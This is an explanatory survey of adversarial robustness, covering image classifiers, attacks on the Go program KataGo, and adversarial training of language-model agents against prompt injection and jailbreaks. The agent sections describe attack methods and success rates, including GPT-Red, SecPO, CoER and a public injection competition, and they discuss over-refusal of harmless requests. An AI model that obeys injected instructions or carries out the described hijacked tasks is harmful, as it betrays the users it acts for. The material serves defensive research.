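For p = 0.95, the upper bound on robust accuracy is 19δ, where δ is the clean error rate. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one with 95% clean accuracy can have up to 95%. Giving up one point of clean accuracy raises the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

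They found similar behaviour in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. Standard training also produced a robust classifier when they restricted it to the more informative pixels. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

### Whether the trade-off is inevitable

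More data does not necessarily remove the trade-off. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. But the benefit shrank as they added examples, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy. In their simplified task, even unlimited data wouldn't remove the trade-off, because an attacked input can be identical to an ordinary input with the other label.

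Photographs may differ from the simplified task, which is set up so that no classifier is both very accurate and robust. People can recognise most photographs despite tiny changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore fragile but useful details. The progress on CIFAR-10 with generated images suggests that better data can reduce the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the loss would disappear on harder tasks, and the gap on CIFAR-100 is still wide.

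Another objection, made in a 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues that Bunzel cites, is that accuracy and robustness could be compatible if researchers defined robustness properly. The usual definition requires a model to give the same answer for every change within the budget, even if the change makes the picture look like something else. Bartoldson's group found such cases, including the horse that no longer looked like a horse. A definition that let the correct answer change with the picture would not penalise a model for changing its answer in such cases.

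This objection is convincing when the label describes what a person would see. It is much less convincing for malware, because a malicious program is still malicious no matter how harmless the attacker makes it look.

### Changes outside the budget

Training for one perturbation budget gives no guarantee under another, even if both seem small. Bunzel's comparison, for example, uses two budgets for CIFAR-10, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1. One lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The other limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5.

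Under the length limit, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5 if the others stay the same, about 16 times as much as the first budget allows. The first budget allows an attacker to change every value by 0.03, which gives a length of about 1.7, more than three times the length limit. Training for either budget therefore leaves out many of the changes that the other permits.

A small patch can exceed both limits. A sticker of 5 by 5 pixels covers about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can set the pixels it covers to any value. Rotating a picture slightly also exceeds the usual budget, because it moves every edge and so changes many pixel values by more than 0.03.

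Gilmer and colleagues reduced the Mądry group's digit classifier to 0% accuracy by changing the background more than the classifier had been trained to withstand. Training on the kind of change an attacker uses helps only partly. Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on rotations and shifts, and it still got nearly half the images wrong under the worst of them.

A developer can include several kinds of image change in training and, for each image, use whichever harms the model's performance most. Running two seven-step attacks on every image takes 15 gradient computations per update, compared with 8 for one attack. The developer also has to predict what attackers will try, and Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of changes depends on the application.

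### Adversarial training in the game of Go

A robust system seems much easier to build for Go. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones, so the rules strictly limit what an attacker can do. Being hard to beat is also part of playing well, so robustness need not reduce ordinary performance. The best programs already play far better than people. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether these advantages are enough to make Go programs robust.

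They studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Several of them had previously trained an attacking program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though human amateurs can beat the attacker. In what is now called the cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network wrongly rates the ring as safe. A person can easily save the ring by capturing the group inside first.

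Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Handwritten positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. They went through this cycle nine times.
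- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its assessment from small areas of the board. The researchers trained a vision transformer, which can directly relate stones that are far apart.

Each defence was tested by training a new attacker to play against a fixed copy of the defended program. The attacker could run the program's network on any position, but couldn't see its weights or gradients. The results depend on how many positions the defended program searches before each move, since more searching usually improves its play. Searching about 64 positions is enough for KataGo to play better than any person.

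| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, compared with the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Handwritten positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Handwritten positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Handwritten positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
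| Nine rounds, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences helped, but none of the defended programs was safe from every new attacker. The program trained on handwritten positions never lost to the original attacker. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games against the nine-round program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. Against undefended KataGo, the original attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

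Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, with rings of different sizes and shapes, or different groups inside the rings. People would find all of these about equally easy to deal with, but the programs had learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. In one quite different attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from recapturing.

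The attacks took little computation only in comparison with training KataGo. The attacker that used 5% as much computation still needed the equivalent of 1,401 days on one V100, a type of graphics processor. The attacker trained against the transformer used more computation in total than the transformer did, although most of that went into the original attacker it started from. But once an attack is known, carrying it out may need no computing at all. A human expert learned to carry out several of these attacks by hand.

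Adversarial training also made KataGo a weaker player. After nine rounds, the hardened program lost 66% of its games against the undefended version it started from, when both searched 4,096 positions per move. The researchers accepted some loss of strength in order to train on more games against attackers, though nothing in the rules of Go makes such a loss unavoidable.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough varied attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but finding those attacks is the difficult part. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues also suggest that programs that learn by playing copies of themselves may explore too few strategies, so training against a varied group of opponents might work better.

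A later network did better against the original attacker. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers and played 720 games from openings that already contained rings. The attacker won 24% of games against this network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. But they didn't train a new attacker against it, which may matter a great deal. Tseng's vision transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original attacker but 78% to an attacker trained to beat it, even though the transformer searched far more positions in the second test.

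KataGo now has transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they misread complicated fights less often, which is encouraging but doesn't show how they would do against a new attacker. Go Magic's interview with KataGo's creator, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, includes circular groups among the problems that Go programs still struggle with.

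### Why networks remain vulnerable

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to many small changes adding up, and Tsipras and colleagues attributed them to networks relying on weak features. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes that a network accepts far too many different inputs as examples of each class. A network's "cat" class contains photographs of cats, but also an enormous number of images that people would see as noise.

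They study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To find members of this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They repeat this many times, then estimate in how many independent directions the resulting images vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the images in direction i. If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the ratio is (1 + 1 + 0)² / (1² + 1² + 0²) = 2.

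For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Another measure, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension, so the network may accept exponentially more images than a person would.

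The same happens with larger images and other kinds of network. On ImageNet, the ratio for a standard network was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. In CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, the set of images that strongly matched a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the set that matched "a photo of a bedroom".

If the images that a network accepts as cats extend in almost every direction, any other image is likely to have one of them nearby. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this by replacing the set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in a space of D dimensions. The dimensions that the ellipsoid lacks add

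(D − d) / 6

to the expected squared distance between it and a random image. For D = 3,072, this is about 509 if d is 20, but only 2 if d is 3,060. The rest of the distance depends on the ellipsoid's size. In their example, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions increased.

This shows how high dimension could make attacks easier, but it doesn't explain attacks within the usual budget. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared length of about 3, far less than 50. Real networks must have confident regions closer to ordinary images than those in the example.

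Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from a standard one with no robust accuracy to some of the best on RobustBench. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random images were further away from them. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was still about 250, or 25 times that of photographs. A few of the images generated from these networks looked recognisably like horses, dogs or deer, while those from the less robust networks mostly looked like noise.

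The correlation is clear, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability, because nobody had trained these networks specifically to reduce dimension. Adversarial training might separately improve robustness and lower the dimension, and the networks also differed in design and training data.

The method of generating the images may also explain part of the correlation. The images start as random noise, which varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. A small change to the noise is enough to make an easily fooled network confident, so the final images are still mostly noise and vary in nearly all directions. A robust network requires larger changes, which may make the images more alike. In that case, vulnerability would cause the high measured dimension, not the other way round.

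The 90% threshold is another complication because it selects a more extreme set of images from a robust network than from a standard one. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident. A more direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional sets without using adversarial examples, then measure whether they resist attacks better.

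### Differences between classes

Robust accuracy is an average, so some classes can be much easier to attack than the overall figure suggests. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, an overall robust accuracy of 73.7% could mean that every class scores about the same, or that nine score 77.5% and one scores 40%. In the second case, an attacker who can choose which class to attack would choose the weak one.

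Salvatore and colleagues found that the participation ratio differs widely between classes within the same network. For the single-step network by Wong and colleagues, which has a robust accuracy of 43%, the ratio was 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs. If their explanation is right, an attacker should find it easier to make another picture pass as a frog than as a dog. This is only indirect evidence, because the ratio measures how varied the images accepted as a given class are, not how often attacks succeed. Before relying on a hardened model, its owner should measure robust accuracy for each class and check which wrong answers attackers can produce, especially where one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the others.

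## Adversarial training of language models and agents

Developers now use adversarial training to protect language models from prompt injections and jailbreaks. Finding damaging inputs is harder with text than with images, and so is telling whether an attack has worked.

### From pixels to text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel, and can only replace it with another. They can use the gradient to estimate which replacements might help, but then have to test them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which tests 128 candidate texts at every step. Instead of gradients, many attackers use a second language model to write an attack and revise it based on the target's responses.

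Text has no natural perturbation budget, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. Threat models for agents therefore limit where the attacker can write, for example to one email, one file or one part of a web page, but put almost no limit on what the attacker writes there.

A slightly altered image keeps its label, so the trainer knows the right answer. Under prompt injection, an agent should likewise do what it would have done without the injected instructions, but someone has to judge whether it did. A program can check whether an agent made a payment more easily than whether a written answer complied with an injected request. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found that one benchmark counts an attack as successful if the answer contains a particular word, even inside another word, as "cat" is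 in "indicate". Of 1,024 answers they checked by hand, this rule wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks. They found no errors in the same answers after adding nine verdicts from three language models and requiring all nine to agree.

Testing against a fixed list of attacks is as misleading for language models as it is for image classifiers. In 2025, researchers used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the published defences they examined.

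### The loop behind the Atlas update

The browser agent that OpenAI rolled out to Atlas users in December 2025 came from a repeating loop. OpenAI describes it roughly as follows:

1. An attacking language model writes a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator shows how the browser agent would behave if it came across the injection during a task. It returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
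3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the simulation several times before submitting a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, makes the attacker more likely to repeat what worked.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed. The agent learns to ignore the injected instructions and carry on with the user's task.
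6. The attacker goes to work on the new agent.

OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The company hopes this advantage and its computing power will let it find attacks before criminals do. The attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found. Records of the attacks also helped OpenAI improve its monitoring and other protections around the model. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

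### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI published results for a larger version of this approach, in which it trained an attacking model called GPT-Red and used it in training GPT-5.6. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *GPT-Red*, and the company's announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), adds results. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red helped train every OpenAI model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

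GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. One round goes like this:

1. The training program picks a task, a defending model, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of the email or file, and sometimes everything the defender did in response.
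3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
4. The defender meets the attack in the middle of its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a varied group of opponents might help Go programs, and OpenAI's experience supports the idea. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

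In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained one defender against a fixed attacker, another against a fixed attacker that could test its attacks first, and a third against an attacker that kept learning. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, with about as much computing as it devotes to reinforcement learning for one of its main models. It then used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red because the model would help criminals.

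### How well GPT-5.6 resists attack

The results for GPT-5.6 vary widely with the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in a copy of a public competition | Below 4% |
| Human participants' attacks from that competition | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
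| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row shows the results of the hardest test. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left out some datasets and all tasks in which an agent writes software. Some errors in this row may come from faulty grading, but the model clearly resists familiar attacks better than unfamiliar ones.

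Training helped with one type of direct injection that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But the two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement.

GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, not against the finished GPT-5.6. It could revise individual attacks during the test, but an attacker retrained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, as newly trained attackers were for the Go programs. However, the test left out the additional protections around OpenAI's products, so real attackers would face more obstacles.

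### SecPO: a different loss and stronger attacks

Few organisations could afford to train something like GPT-Red. Chen and colleagues at Berkeley developed a cheaper method, SecPO, and compared it with Meta-SecAlign, which they describe as the best earlier defence built into a model's weights.

To train a model with Meta-SecAlign, the developer takes an ordinary instruction and the text it applies to, then uses a fixed template to insert a second instruction into the text. The model learns to prefer an answer that follows the user over one that follows the insertion. It does this through direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of teaching a model to prefer one answer to another without straying too far from its original behaviour. DPO and SecPO both minimise

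L = −log σ( β · log[π(y₊ | x_inj) / r₊] − β · log[π(y₋ | x_inj) / r₋] )

- x_inj is the input with the injection. x_clean is the same input without it.
- y₊ is the answer that follows the user, and y₋ is the answer that follows the injection.
- π(y | x_inj) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y.
- r₊ and r₋ are reference probabilities for the two answers, taken from the original, undefended model.
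- β is a weight, set to 0.1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The DPO and SecPO losses differ only in the reference. DPO uses the undefended model's probabilities for x_inj, which keeps the new model close to one that tends to follow injections. SecPO instead uses the probabilities for x_clean, so the new model stays close to how the undefended model behaves when there is no attack.

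A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose that on the clean input, the undefended model's log-probabilities are −20 for the right answer and −60 for the wrong one. The injection changes them to −50 and −20, so the model now prefers the wrong answer. Both losses push the model in the same direction, with a strength proportional to σ(−m), where m is the whole expression inside the outer brackets:

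| Log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers on the injected input | Strength with DPO | Strength with SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: −50 and −20 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Later, when they match the clean input: −20 and −60 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

By the second row, DPO has almost stopped changing the model because the model has already moved far from its starting point, while SecPO continues to change it. In a real training run, DPO reduced the average log-probability of the wrong answers to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

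Chen and colleagues also replaced the fixed template with attacks on the model as it trained. For each example, they ran 30 rounds in which one language model generated eight injections, the model in training responded to them, and another language model scored the results. The best of the 240 injections went into the training set. The 19,157 examples required about 4.6 million attempts in total. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, plus the use of the two other models.

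They then reused the stored injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight processors. These are the attack success rates for the larger model:

| Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search, up to 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Tree search, up to 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
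| Attacker trained against each model, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search against an agent with tools, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

In the first four rows, which use the same tasks, adaptive attacks succeed at most 13.3% of the time against SecPO and up to 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. These figures come from different attacks, but the gap is just as large when both face the same attack. Meta-SecAlign looks nearly as good as SecPO against fixed templates but gives almost no protection against an attacker who adapts.

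The 13.3% came from training on stored injections designed to fool the smaller Llama model, so it is not strictly a result of adversarial training. Llama itself, attacked throughout its training, did about as well, with rates between 7.0% and 12.3%. Strong attacks therefore seem reusable, which could save other developers most of the cost. Of the two changes to the method, training on strong attacks reduced success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

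The objection to the GPT-Red results doesn't apply to the attacker in the fourth row, which was trained separately against each finished model. But that attacker had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better. The method also relies on the application to label text from untrusted sources for the model, which is easy for a stranger's email but may be hard for a document that several people have edited.

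### Attackers that adapt within a task

An agent may read many emails or pages during a task, so an attacker can learn from a failed injection and try another. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents against an attacker that sees their visible actions and can write a new injection at each place it controls. The agent and attacker both train by reinforcement learning against current and earlier versions of each other, so that the agent doesn't forget how to handle old attacks.

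The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe but failing the task, and −1 if the attack succeeds. Refusing to act therefore scores higher than letting an attack succeed but lower than completing the task safely.

After this training, the attackers that had emerged from it attacked two stronger language models. The researchers kept 5,760 examples in which these models resisted any attack and completed the task, and trained the agent to imitate them. These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter model in 1,187 test cases with an adaptive attacker:

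| Training | Attack success rate | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Attacker and agent trained together | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| The same, with earlier versions as opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training the agent and attackers together still left the agent vulnerable to a quarter of attacks, and most of the improvement came from imitating stronger models. But the earlier stages also helped, since in matched comparisons imitation worked best when the agent had already trained against attackers and when the examples came from models that those attackers were attacking.

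The 0.2% figure calls for caution similar to that for the GPT-Red results. The attacker in this test revised its injections during each task, but it was the same attacker for every agent and had not trained against the final agent. SecPO's results are more convincing in this respect, although Chen and colleagues mostly tested single answers rather than long tasks in which the attacker gets feedback.

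### A public competition

Human attackers provide a check on these automated tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user.

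Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as email or shopping services were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

These rates count every attempt, including those that participants chose not to submit for judging after seeing the response. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, about 13% succeeded. The rates also do not show how many scenarios were vulnerable. Participants found a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

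The organisers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the others. None of the attacks they had collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a new model only with attacks that beat weak models may therefore overestimate its robustness.

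Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single injection, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually know less, but they may be more skilled than the participants. When OpenAI recreated the competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Dziemian and colleagues recommend both training agents and limiting what they can do.

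The competition compared finished products, so it can't show how much of the difference came from adversarial training. It does suggest that general ability isn't enough, since scores on a difficult science test were only weakly correlated with resistance to attack, and that correlation could easily have been due to chance.

### Figures from system cards

Developers publish more recent figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 57.1% even with them. The coding result alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk of letting the same model use a computer.

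The measured attack success rate depends as much on the choice of attacks as on the setting. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, at 0.5%, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate of 4.7% for a single attempt in another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks. Neither figure is the model's true vulnerability, and figures from different tests don't show whether one model is safer than another.

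In later cards, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's external prompt-injection benchmark, though its overall resistance to attacks on agents was similar to that of two earlier models. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than its predecessor.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. When someone reports a new jailbreak after release, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes it and tests again. The scale of the search is reassuring, but we can't tell from it how many jailbreaks remain.

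### Whether larger models are easier to defend

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how the cost of adversarial training changes with model size. It used data from an earlier study by Howe and colleagues, who had trained eight language models with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters to recognise spam, then trained them further on GCG attacks. Canale preregistered the analysis, publishing the plan before looking at the results.

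The target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with clean accuracy within two percentage points of its starting value. If N is the number of parameters, the cost of reaching this target changed as follows:

adversarial examples needed ∝ N^(−0.42)

computing needed ∝ N^(0.60)

A model ten times as large therefore needed only about 38% as many examples, but each example took more computing, so the total computing was about four times as high. The computing needed for original training grew even faster with model size. Reaching the target therefore took a smaller share of it in larger models, falling from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

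The result depended on training with a strong attack. When Howe and colleagues trained the models on an attack that replaced tokens at random, no model of any size reached the target against GCG. GCG's lowest success rates ranged from 15% to 35% across tasks. A larger model therefore can't make up for weak attacks in training, which agrees with the failure of Meta-SecAlign's fixed templates.

The exponents may not apply to today's assistants, because the models were small classifiers with a single, clearly defined task, and GCG was the attack in both training and testing. The smaller models also trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which may have inflated their computing requirements. Among the four smallest models, which shared a training schedule, the computing exponent was 0.25, with an uncertainty range of −0.37 to 0.87.

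Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measured how much computing an attacker needs. They compared the 0.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with no extra adversarial training. To reach a 50% success rate with GCG, an attacker needed 20 times as much computing for the larger model. With ready-made jailbreak templates, the attacker needed only 2.8 times as much, and ten attempts still succeeded 94% of the time.

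Even the factor of 20 overstates the benefit of size. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes about 15 times as much computing, and the attacker needed only about a third more steps. Size alone gives little protection, especially against attacks that need little computing, although Canale's results suggest that adversarial training is more efficient on larger models.

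Safety training can also protect a model against one attack while making it more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained to resist harmful requests in ordinary language. An attack that used a language model to rewrite its prompts succeeded 75% of the time after the training, down from 98%. But the success rate of GCG, which produces strings that don't look like ordinary language, rose from 36% to 67%.

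### Over-refusal and lost usefulness

For a language model, the counterpart of lost clean accuracy is often over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so attack success rates mean little without a measure of how much useful work the model still does.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and reports that its normal capabilities were unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures. In Anthropic's tests of computer security requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

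SecPO seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 88.9% on six tests of mathematics, science and following instructions before training, and 89.1% after. Chen and colleagues also tested it on tasks in which the agent has to change its plans because of something it reads. A model that had learned to ignore all untrusted text would do badly on these tasks, but Qwen3.6-27B completed 71.7% of them both before and after training.

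The trade-off was clearer in a study of five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained models to respond to an attacked prompt as they would to the clean one, much as the stability term in TRADES does for images. One method matched the model's written output, including its reasoning, and the other matched its internal activity just before it began to write. Both methods trained on fixed attacks.

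On one of the five models, GPT-OSS-20B, matching the output looked better against fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 29.6%. It did worse against an attacker trained to beat each model, with attacks succeeding 57.4% of the time, compared with 37.0%. On another model, Phi-4-reasoning, matching the output protected better against a trained attacker, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell sharply, and the protection was lost in settings that preserved accuracy.

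An agent can also resist an injection and still fail to do its job. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) counted only completed tasks when they trained a small web agent to fill in forms on simulated pages. Their attacker earned a reward only if its injection made the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Training raised the completion rate from 74.9% to 81.3% without an attack, and from 23.0% to only 30.7% when the attacker was a powerful language model not used in training.

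## Limiting the damage a fooled model can do

Every training method described so far leaves a model that some attacks can still fool. An owner can accept this and arrange the rest of the system so that a fooled model does little harm.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, recommend this approach after using full access to the code and models to attack machine-learning systems with millions of users. Security engineers usually assume that some parts of a system are insecure, and try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. The weaknesses that Evtimov and colleagues found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If the first model failed to stop a bad input, the later ones had to process something they weren't designed for, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

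### Removing what the attacker gains

Raff and colleagues looked at eight well-known attacks and recommended robust machine learning for only two. For most of the others, they thought a change outside the model would be enough, or that the owner didn't need to do anything.

A Chinese government tax office used face recognition to check the identity of people submitting invoices. Fraudsters stole photographs of other people, used deepfake software to make the faces respond like live ones, and collected $77 million. Adversarial training would probably not have helped, because the faces did match the stolen identities. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving each of them a cryptographic key for signing invoices. A fraudster with a perfect copy of someone's face would still need that person's key. But honest users would have to travel to register and keep their keys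 safe, and fraudsters might start stealing keys.

In another case, researchers fooled a system that recognises people by their voices. The system accepted an impostor when a sound they had designed was played while the impostor was speaking. The attack seemed to require a room of known size and a particular distance from the microphone. Raff and colleagues propose accepting only calls from devices that the customer has registered, so that the system would reject a stranger's phone however convincing the voice. This works only if the system can identify the phone reliably, and the phone number is not enough because callers can fake it.

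Raff and colleagues proposed both fixes but didn't test them. They also describe a case with no easy fix outside the model. Researchers studied a commercial malware detector, found text that it associated with trusted programs, and added this text to malicious files. Anyone could obtain the detector and study it at home, so Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable defences.

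### Permissions for an email agent

The simplest limit for agents is that a model that reads someone's text should have only that person's permissions. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), attributes this rule to an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

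A stranger is allowed to email a user, but not to search the user's inbox, read their calendar, delete their messages or write in their name. An assistant that reads the inbox should therefore lose the tools for doing these things once it has opened a stranger's email. Some of the requests below come from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025).

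| The user's request | What the assistant can do under the rule |
|---|---|
| "Summarise this email from a stranger" | Summarise it, without access to the rest of the inbox |
| "What is the status of Project A?" | Summarise each sender's messages separately, because one sender may not read another's |
| "Tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week" | Send the message, if ordinary software picks the recipients and the model reads no outside text |
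| "Reply with the information this sender wants" | Summarise the request, but leave the user to find the information and send it |
| "Do everything on the to-do list on this web page" | Show the user the list |

Under this rule, the Atlas agent in OpenAI's demonstration couldn't have sent the user's resignation after reading the malicious email. It couldn't have written the out-of-office reply either, so the system would have had to start another copy of the model that hadn't read the email.

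The rule doesn't stop an attacker from planting a false request in a summary, as in the invoice that Barracuda found, because writing a summary requires no special permissions. A company could protect itself by phoning the supplier to confirm every change of payment details.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent do more with untrusted text by dividing the work between two models:

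1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails, files or web pages. It writes a short program for carrying out the request.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores whatever the tools return in variables. The planning model never sees their contents.
3. If the task requires reading or summarising text, the program passes it to a second model, which has no tools.
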